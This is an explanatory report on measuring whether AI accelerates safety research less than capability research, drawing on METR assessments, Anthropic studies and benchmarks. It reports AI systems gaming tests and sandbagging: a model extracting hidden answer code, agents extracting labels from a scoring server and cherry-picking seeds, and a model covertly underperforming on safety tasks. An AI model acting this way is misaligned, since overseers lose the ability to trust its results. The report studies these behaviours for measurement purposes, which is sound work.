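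The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark estimates come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. As Brinsa explains, the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. According to Bot Mutiny, the lower figure of 1.4 could be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

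METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively put AI's share at 80% for October 2026, and other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

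These figures describe the pace of capability progress, so researchers themselves may have sped up much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more:

1. Capability grows with both training compute and better algorithms. If only algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
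2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, labour must speed up by the square of that number, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so after several months of faster progress the necessary speedup is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

This is close to the 12 times that staff reported in the Slack polls, but the match is weak confirmation because the calculation is very sensitive to the importance of labour. Under Greenblatt's rougher formula, which omits the third step, labour has to be only about 3.5 times as fast for the same doubling.

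None of this measures safety research. The index rises when models do better on well-specified tasks, and it could have risen just as fast if Anthropic's interpretability and evaluation work had made no progress. METR did plan to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capability, which bears directly on the comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The fifteen people interviewed would be too few to estimate a difference between fields, even if half of them worked on safety.

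METR also reviewed Anthropic's published claims about its own speedup. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. From one leading indicator in that version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then. When a company publishes only whether it has crossed a threshold, small differences in judgement can change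 the answer, and readers can't use that answer to compare speedups in two fields.

### What Anthropic and Google measure themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measures: how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. On the first measure, Claude led an estimated 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The estimate combines all of the company's AI R&D, so Claude might lead a third of capability research and hardly any safety research, or the reverse. Only the computing measure separates the two fields, but it tracks resources, and safety research could fall behind in results while receiving a steady share of computing power.

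Chan and colleagues cite a less direct measure, a 2026 figure from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates half of the new code at Google. The figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't isolate AI research or separate safety research from capability research. It also counts code, which can grow without research getting faster.

### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, using the company's published figure for code output. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

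Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, that researchers divide their time to maximize their research output, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution ε is 1, researchers still spend half their time coding. They produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, so their research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

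For other values of ε, people change how they spend their time. If s is the speedup of coding and U is the gain in research output, total code output rises by:

M = s^ε × U^(1−ε)

Setting M to 8 and calculating U as in the earlier formula for substitution gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
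| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The gain in research hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people will spend little time on it, so AI must make coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, people will code for most of the day, and a smaller speedup is enough. Kwa thinks coding is probably at most 23 times as fast and takes up at least 17% of researchers' time, which would put ε above 0.5.

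The exception is a strict bottleneck, where every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work (ε = 0). Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double the hours they spend on everything else, so they would do twice as much research and need twice as much code. They would have no use for eight times as much, so Kwa concludes that other work can't be a strict bottleneck. But one could accept the bottleneck and reject a different assumption. The gain would then be at most twofold, and at least three quarters of the code would add nothing to research.

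Some of the new code is probably worth little. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers whose output Kwa could compare with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the simplest formula gives a gain of 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, and may spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

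Kwa still thinks the gain from coding agents is probably more than twofold, with a central estimate of about 2.5-fold. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a twofold gain plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is only about 2.7-fold. The simplest formula then gives a 1.6-fold gain.

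Researchers could apply Kwa's method to each field separately if companies published code output by team. Suppose coding made up 40% of safety research and 70% of capability research before AI, as in the invented 100-hour projects, and that useful code output rose eightfold in both. With ε at 1 and no AI help with other work, the gains would be 8^0.4, or 2.3, for safety and 8^0.7, or 4.3, for capability, a safety-to-capability ratio of 0.54. But code output may be a worse measure of progress in safety research than in capability research, because writing more safety tests doesn't settle what their results mean.

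### What a company could publish

A company could make the comparison possible by releasing the following figures separately for safety and capability research:

- **Survey answers.** The exact question, how many people in each field received it, how many answered, and the spread of their estimates.
- **Hours per finished piece of work.** The same recurring tasks each quarter, with checking and later repairs in their own categories.
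- **Errors.** The share of a random sample of results in which an independent reviewer finds a serious fault, along with how closely the reviewer looked.
- **Resources.** Headcount, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running agents.
- **Access dates.** When each team first got to use each internal model. METR used the dates on which most of Anthropic's staff gained access to place unreleased models on a timeline. Dates by team would show whether safety researchers had to wait longer.
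- **Treatment of mixed work.** How the company classified projects that serve both fields, and how the results change if it classifies them the other way.

Most of this would take little effort, since companies already run surveys and keep personnel and computing records. Hours and errors would be harder to track, but they come closest to measuring a quality-adjusted speedup.

A company can publish a relative speedup without revealing a training method or even how fast its capability research is going, so commercial secrecy is a weaker objection here than it was to releasing the evidence METR saw. The company in the invented time logs could release the 0.63 figure and the tripling of checking in safety work while keeping every project confidential. Someone independent would need to see the underlying hours to confirm the figure. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations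 with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, so they could confirm such a figure if the company collected the data by field.

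## How can safety tasks be matched with capability tasks?

Company records come from projects that differ in many ways. If an interpretability team reports a smaller speedup than a pre-training team, the cause may be the subject, or it may be longer projects, fewer chips or less coding. Researchers can separate these causes by pairing a safety task with a capability task that has a different aim but similar length, code, computing power, prior literature and required skill. Some people do each task with AI and others do it without, and comparing the speedups on the two tasks gives a relative speedup for that pair.

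### What to hold constant

The safety task and the capability task should take skilled people about the same time without AI. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates these times for most of its own tests by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts.

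Leaving out failed attempts can distort a comparison. Suppose five people would need 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 hours for a capability task and 6, 7, 8, 14 and 20 hours for a safety task, and everyone stops after ten hours. The geometric mean time for successful attempts is 7.9 hours for capability and 7.0 for safety, although the true mean for safety is 9.9. If AI cut both tasks to three hours, the safety speedup divided by the capability speedup would appear to be 0.88 instead of 1.25.

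In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts in METR's data lengthened the estimated time horizons of AI systems by 28% to 47%. An error in only one field's baselines distorts the relative speedup, whereas one that affects both fields equally cancels out.

Safety and capability tasks need closer matching by length when they take people more than 30 minutes than when they take 2 to 30 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the time people needed for 228 tasks with how hard the tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. A 5-minute safety task and a 25-minute capability task might therefore be about equally hard for AI, while a one-hour task and a five-hour task would not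 be.

Organisers can match the amount of code by starting both tasks from programs of similar size and checking how many lines people change. They need to match the length of each run as well as the total computing power, because someone who can test forty ideas a day learns faster than someone who can test four. They can match prior literature by counting the published solutions and tutorials for each task. The easiest way to match skill is to recruit people who can do both tasks.

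Here are three possible pairs, with invented figures.

| | Training to a target | Building an evaluation | Reproducing a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety task | Train a sparse autoencoder until it reproduces a model's internal activity accurately enough | Build a test that detects when a model deceives its user | Reproduce the main figure of a paper on detecting lies from a model's internal activity |
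| Capability task | Train a small language model until its error in predicting text is low enough | Build a test of how well a model repairs faulty code | Reproduce the main figure of a paper on a faster training method |
| Human baseline | 8 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| Starting code | 600 lines | 300 lines | 2,000 lines from each paper |
| Computing power | One chip, ten minutes per run | The same number of queries to ten models | One chip, two hours per run |
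| Prior literature | Tutorials, but no public solution to this version | One survey article and twenty sample questions | Two papers from the same month, newer than the AI's training data |
| People | Engineers who have trained both kinds of network | Researchers who have built both kinds of test | Graduate students who know neither paper |
| Finished when | The network meets the target on hidden data | The test correctly sorts models with a known difference | The main values are within 10% of the organisers' own |

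### Training to a target

As a language model reads a piece of text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature the autoencoder has learned, and each z measures how active that feature is. Almost every z must be zero so people can see which few features are present. Fidelity is how close ĥ is to h. The target might be an average squared error below 10% of the variance of h, with no more than 50 features active at once. For the capability task, the target is a value of the language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text.

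Both tasks involve changing a training program, waiting ten minutes and reading a number. An AI system that can do one should be able to do the other, so a relative speedup far from 1 would be surprising.

But the fidelity target is a weaker guide to what safety researchers want. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used artificial data whose true features were known, and found that one type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction of the data by exploiting noise, without learning the true features. Other measures have problems too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) concluded that researchers should stop using two of the metrics in the standard test suite, and that even the most reliable metric struggled to separate variants of the same design. An AI agent could therefore reach the fidelity target four times as fast without helping anyone understand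 the model. Adding artificial data to the task and counting how many true features the autoencoder recovers would partly guard against this.

Strict rules also narrow what a pair of tasks can measure. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can build other agents, argues that tight constraints can reduce AI development to tuning the settings of an existing system. A pair with a fixed program and budget would miss larger improvements that an agent might find outside those limits.

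### Building an evaluation

For the second pair, the organisers need models whose differences they already know. They could train five models to hide a particular fact from users and leave five honest, then weaken the coding ability of five others and leave another five intact. Participants aren't told which models were altered. Each writes a hundred test questions and a scoring program, and passes if the scores correctly separate the altered models from the unaltered ones.

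A pass is stronger evidence that the coding test works than that the deception test works. Running a repaired program shows whether the repair works, whoever wrote it. But a model that the organisers trained to hide one fact may behave differently from a model that has learned to deceive on its own, so a test that catches the first might miss the second. Experts who don't know which tests were built with AI help should therefore also judge whether each test is good enough to use, and return it for revision if it isn't.

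These revisions could change the result. Suppose both tests take 12 hours by hand and 4 with AI to pass the automatic check, so both speedups are 3. The experts' revisions add one hour to the coding test and eight to the deception test, with or without AI. The coding test now takes 13 hours by hand and 5 with AI, a speedup of 2.6. The deception test takes 20 hours by hand and 12 with AI, a speedup of 1.67, so the relative speedup falls from 1 to 0.64. The tasks also no longer have the same human baseline. The organisers could restore the match by dropping the revisions, but that would exclude the stage where the tasks differ most.

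### Reproducing a paper

Reproduction tasks are the easiest to match because success means the same thing in safety and capability research. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers for their trial. To avoid this problem, the organisers of a matched pair should first reproduce both figures themselves.

Experimenters could also include papers whose main result fails when someone repeats the experiment with a different random seed, and record how often participants notice. This would show whether people who use AI finish sooner because they check less. However, reproducing a paper doesn't involve choosing the question or designing the experiment. If AI helps less with those steps, and safety researchers spend more of their time on them than capability researchers do, reproduction times will overstate how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capability research.

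### The trap of matching on a cause

In all three pairs, people work towards a standard that someone can check, so the tasks match on clear feedback as well as on length, code and computing power. But unclear feedback may be one reason AI speeds up safety research less than capability research. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, for example when an AI system hides its misbehaviour. Matching on clear feedback leaves this part of the difference out of the comparison. Similarly, a study comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs would miss the deaths that smoking causes by damaging lungs.

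Suppose each field does 100 hours of work without AI, divided as follows:

| | Hours on clear tasks | Hours on unclear tasks | Speedup on clear tasks | Speedup on unclear tasks | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30 | 70 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.52 |
| Capability | 70 | 30 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.67 |

Matched pairs of clear tasks would give a relative speedup of 1, and matched pairs of unclear tasks would give 0.8. The relative speedup for all the work in the two fields is 0.57. All three figures are correct because each measures the relative speedup for a different set of tasks.

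Researchers need matched pairs of tasks, preferably at several levels of clarity, to find out whether equally checkable safety and capability tasks gain equally from AI. If they want to know whether typical safety work gains as much as typical capability work, they should instead sample at random from the work each field does, in proportion to the hours it takes, without matching. A company that wants to know whether its safety methods will be ready in time needs this random sample. The same choice about whether to match applies to length, computing power and literature. For example, if safety projects last longer than capability projects, matching on length removes any effect of that difference.

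Researchers with both kinds of data can also calculate how much each cause contributes. In the example, if safety researchers had the same mix of clear and unclear tasks as capability researchers, their speedup would be 2.35, which is 0.88 of the capability speedup. The difference in mix accounts for the remaining factor of 0.65. Most of the shortfall would then come from having fewer checkable tasks, so turning unclear safety questions into checkable ones would help more than closing the small gap between the fields in how well AI handles unclear tasks.

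Pairs of unclear tasks are harder to build, but capability research does include some unclear tasks. In *RSI Arena* (2026), agents turn a newly pre-trained model into an assistant that people find useful, then improve it using its users' ratings. Benchmark progress only partly matched people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.73. A matching safety task might be to train an assistant to admit when it is unsure, with users again judging the result.

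### What the capability suites measure

Most existing suites consist of clear tasks. METR (2026) expanded the suite it uses to measure time horizons to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. In follow-up work, METR found that AI systems do much worse when someone judges their output as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

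By May 2026 the best models were near the limit of this suite, and METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on harder tasks. Public models succeeded about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take people up to 27 hours, and this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

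METR added some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found nothing useful in the evaluations the models designed, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, as Kinniment and colleagues also found.

Optimisation and evaluation design are poorly matched as a capability task and a safety task because they differ in clarity as well as in aim. The results therefore show that AI is weaker at judgement, which both fields need. They also come from AI working alone, so they don't measure how much it helps people.

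The NanoGPT speedrun would suit a matched pair as the capability task. It is a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 attempts by 18 models at a version of the contest that focuses on the training algorithm. Models are scored on the share of the gap to the human record that they close. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 82%.

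### SAEScientist-Bench

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on an interpretability task. The agents worked with existing sparse autoencoders, each with 131,072 features, for Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. Given a concept such as "Portuguese text" or "tax filing", an agent had to find the feature that best represents it. The agent wrote short texts with and without the concept, saw which features responded, and could repeat this any number of times before choosing a feature. Each agent attempted all 20 concepts three times.

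Tan and colleagues then compared the chosen feature with a reference feature that experts had selected. They used three scores:

- Rank measures how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with all the other features. If the reference feature has average position r₁ and the agent's has r₂, the score is 100 × 2r₁ / (r₁ + r₂). An agent whose feature comes 30th when the reference comes 10th scores 50.
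- Selectivity depends on the probability, p, that the feature responds more to a text with the concept than to one without it. The score is 100 × (2p − 1), or zero if that is negative.
- Steering tests cause and effect. Tan and colleagues add the feature to the model's internal activity while it writes, and an AI judge rates from 0 to 4 how much the concept appears. They subtract the rating for normal output or for a random change of the same size, whichever is higher, and rescale the result to 100.

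| Score | Best agent | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| Selectivity | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |
| Average of the three | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 85.6 |

The agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to a concept, but the features the agents found had much less effect on what the model wrote. Agents sometimes ran a good experiment and misread the results. In one attempt at the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature that responded more to the English sentence than to the Portuguese one.

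Even here, the right answer depends partly on judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature with perfect selectivity and slightly better steering than the reference, but the feature responded weakly, so its rank score was 4 and its average was 64. A researcher who wanted to steer the model might have preferred it to the reference.

Eight of the ten agents used models that also had at least a day of results in Prime Intellect's contest, so the two suites allow a rough comparison.

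| Model | SAEScientist-Bench average | Share of NanoGPT gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 26% |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.81, or 0.71 if one counts only the first 24 hours of each NanoGPT attempt. Eight models are too few for a precise figure, but the pattern fits Cotton-Barratt's claim that empirical safety research and capability research need many of the same abilities. The correlation doesn't give a relative speedup, because the scores are in different units and neither suite measures how long a person would take with and without AI.

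### METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten business days. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and another tested conceptual reasoning with a collection of arguments that people had rated. METR wasn't paid, and it approved the final summary after Anthropic had reviewed and edited it.

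Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers, and that external testing supported Anthropic's view of the model's AI R&D abilities. These conclusions cover AI R&D as a whole, so they don't show whether the model helps safety research less than capability research.

Using both tasks keeps the model, the tester and the access period the same. But the speedrun and the argument task differ in subject, code, computing power and clarity, so a gap between their results can't show that the aim caused it. Repeating both tests on every new model would be more informative. If speedrun results kept improving while conceptual reasoning stayed level, AI help with conceptual safety work would probably be falling behind.

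The organisers would need a common unit to compare gains, such as human time, because ten more points may be easier to gain on one task than on the other. In METR's November pilot, switching to a newer model made people 1.8 times as fast. METR could run the same experiment with a conceptual task, such as finding the main flaw in a safety argument. If the newer model made people only 1.2 times as fast on that task, the speedup factor would be two thirds as large as in the pilot.

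### The call for a broad safety benchmark

In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (22 November 2026), frmsaul called for a large benchmark covering many kinds of safety research. Capability research already has benchmarks for recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI), including Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Safety research has only narrower ones, such as SAEScientist-Bench and AuditBench, which tests methods for finding hidden behaviour in models. Companies also build or buy safety research tasks for internal use.

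frmsaul thinks a broad benchmark would tell researchers which tasks they can safely hand to which models. It would also give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a public ranking to compete on, and so increase demand for safety tasks to train models with. The proposal concentrates on number-go-up tasks, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. People would still choose the metrics and develop threat models, but they would have more time for it.

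Some safety advances also make models more capable. frmsaul expects this downside to be small because capability research already gets so much money and talent. The larger problem for measurement is that companies would train models on tasks like those in the benchmark, so scores would rise faster than AI's usefulness for safety work that the benchmark leaves out. A broad benchmark would still be a good source of clear tasks for matched pairs if its designers recorded human baseline times and kept some tasks private.

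### Contamination, saturation and agent setup

Private tasks matter because a model may have seen the answers to public ones during training. For example, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) explains how Brunborg cut the NanoGPT speedrun record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. A model trained on that explanation could copy the method, and the test would then partly measure memory. If the paired safety task has no public solution, AI will seem to help capability research more. In SAEScientist-Bench, the agents had no internet access, but the reference features come from a public website, so a model could have learned about some of them during training.

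An AI's familiarity with the general literature is different from knowing the answer to a task. If capability researchers have more published work to build on, AI's knowledge of that work gives them a real advantage, and matching tasks on the amount of literature removes that advantage from the comparison.

Saturation hides differences at the top of a scale. The best agent's selectivity score of 92.9 leaves little room to improve, while its steering score could still double. Timed tasks have a similar limit. If reading the instructions and submitting the result takes half an hour of an eight-hour task, no AI system can give a speedup above 16. If a capability task had reached this limit, safety would seem to catch up.

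Results also depend on the agent setup, meaning the software, instructions and time that a model gets. In Prime Intellect's contest, Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap with one set of tools and 46% with another, even though the second attempt ran for longer. Fable 5 had closed about 41% after one day and 82% after almost nine. METR chooses and adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks before the main test. A comparison of two fields needs practice tasks from both, or the setup will favour the field it was tuned for.

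Cheating can affect results even more than setup does. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. If one task in a matched pair is easier to cheat on, the rule for scoring cheating could determine whether safety or capability research appears to gain more.

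### Models that hold back on safety work

In arguing for the benchmark, frmsaul notes that OpenAI has reported that one of its models covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. If a model does this only on safety tasks, the difference between its scores on a matched pair will reflect its willingness to do each kind of work as well as its ability.

Suppose both tasks in a pair take eight hours by hand and two with AI, but in a fifth of the safety attempts the model deliberately produces useless work. If people notice, they lose those two hours and spend eight more doing the task themselves. The average safety task then takes 3.6 hours, its speedup falls from 4 to 2.2, and the relative speedup is 0.56. If nobody notices, the measured relative speedup stays at 1, even though a fifth of the safety results are worthless.

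Whether to correct for this depends on the question. Safety researchers who use the model get less help, so an estimate of their current speedup should include that reduction. But the reduction doesn't show that safety research is inherently harder to speed up, since the same model might help them much more if its developer fixed its behaviour.

A matched pair that differs only in its stated purpose could help detect the problem. The organisers would give a model the same autoencoder task many times, describing it at random either as part of a tool for catching deceptive AI or as a way to compress data. The code, target and required skill would be identical, so consistently worse results under the safety description would suggest that the stated purpose was responsible. Equal results would be less informative, because the model might recognise an interpretability task from the code whatever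 the description.

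## What have fully automated safety experiments shown?

Some AI agents now propose safety experiments, run them and analyse the results without step-by-step human direction. Researchers call such an agent an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. In two Anthropic studies published in 2026, teams of these agents scored higher than human safety researchers on the same problems. But neither study measured how long people and agents take to reach the same result, so neither provides an estimate of the speedup.

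### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April) describes work on a small version of this problem, with a weak language model in place of the people. The weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes. Researchers then train a stronger model on those labels and hope it will do better than the weak one. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

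The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student is 65%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each had its own workspace, without the correct labels, and could share findings and code with the others and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

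The researchers found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but a few struck them as alien. One of these, which achieved a PGR of 0.75, was to train the strong model on only half of the examples, with preference given to those where the weak teacher's label matched how the strong model already grouped similar texts.

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to new kinds of data, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied on guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

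A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, found a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because they tried only one simple way of getting the model to compare replies. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it had a PGR of 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production.

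The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the PGR rose. Others tried many random seeds (the starting values for training) and kept the luckiest. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. However, the agents could still check their ideas against the test data as often as they liked, so the results on new kinds of data are better evidence than the 0.97.

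### Ten measurable failures

In the second study, from August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models. The paper originally had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each failure, the harness (the software that organises the agents' work) ran as follows:

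1. Four agents survey earlier research and write a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 start work in parallel. Each reads the guide and a leaderboard, then chooses a training method.
3. The agent describes the method in a short paper before it has any results, so it can't invent a justification afterwards.
4. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
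5. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
6. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.
7. Each agent starts again in a fresh session, with notes on what it has tried. The run ends after 48 hours, or earlier if scores stop improving.

The agents try to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator measures the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and calculates what share of it the method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that improve every benchmark. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 33%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

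On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. This seems to depend partly on having the agents improve scores on several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve scores on a single benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on one unseen benchmark, and it made the model worse on another.

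The evaluator also tests general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. It rejects a method if the trained model is clearly worse on any of them, but the tests are small, so a method can pass despite a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check rules out a collapse in ability, but some of the safety gains may have come with a smaller but real loss.

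The human comparison used 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored each idea. The 28 researchers never saw the scores and couldn't revise their ideas.

| Failure | Share of gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas | Hours until agents beat the best human idea |
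|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 0 | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination (claims that the source doesn't support) | 40% | 0 | – |
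| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 0 | – |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). The size of the lead depends on the comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, an average of the winners from several runs, while the average across all six human ideas was 20%. The best human idea closed about 68%, compared with 82% for the agents' winner in the main run.

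Models trained with the winning methods also did better than the untrained models in nearly all of the audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises conversations to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the result. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents were trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The result also covers only ten failures, whereas Anthropic's own training must address many others.

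An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the study. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted essentially the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a winning method.

### Many agents, few ideas

In both studies, agents working in parallel tended to settle on the same few ideas. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas in the first study into eleven families. Agents without an assigned direction soon concentrated on a few families, such as training a model on its own predictions, and reached a PGR almost three times the human result. Agents assigned different starting directions explored more widely and reached a PGR of 0.97.

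In the second study, different starting points didn't help. Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. For jailbreaks, they also gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea. These teams began with more varied methods, equivalent to an even split across about 3.7 families, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, every type of team was using the equivalent of about 1.3 families.

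The two results may differ because the first study assigned vague directions and the second assigned specific methods. In early tests for the first study, agents did much worse with a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance than with vague directions. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that one more human proposal added little. They warn that it doesn't show whether human ideas help in general, because all the agents read research that people had written.

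Convergence didn't clearly lower the scores in the second study. In one test, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. In the Petri audit, the winning method did much better than usual on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

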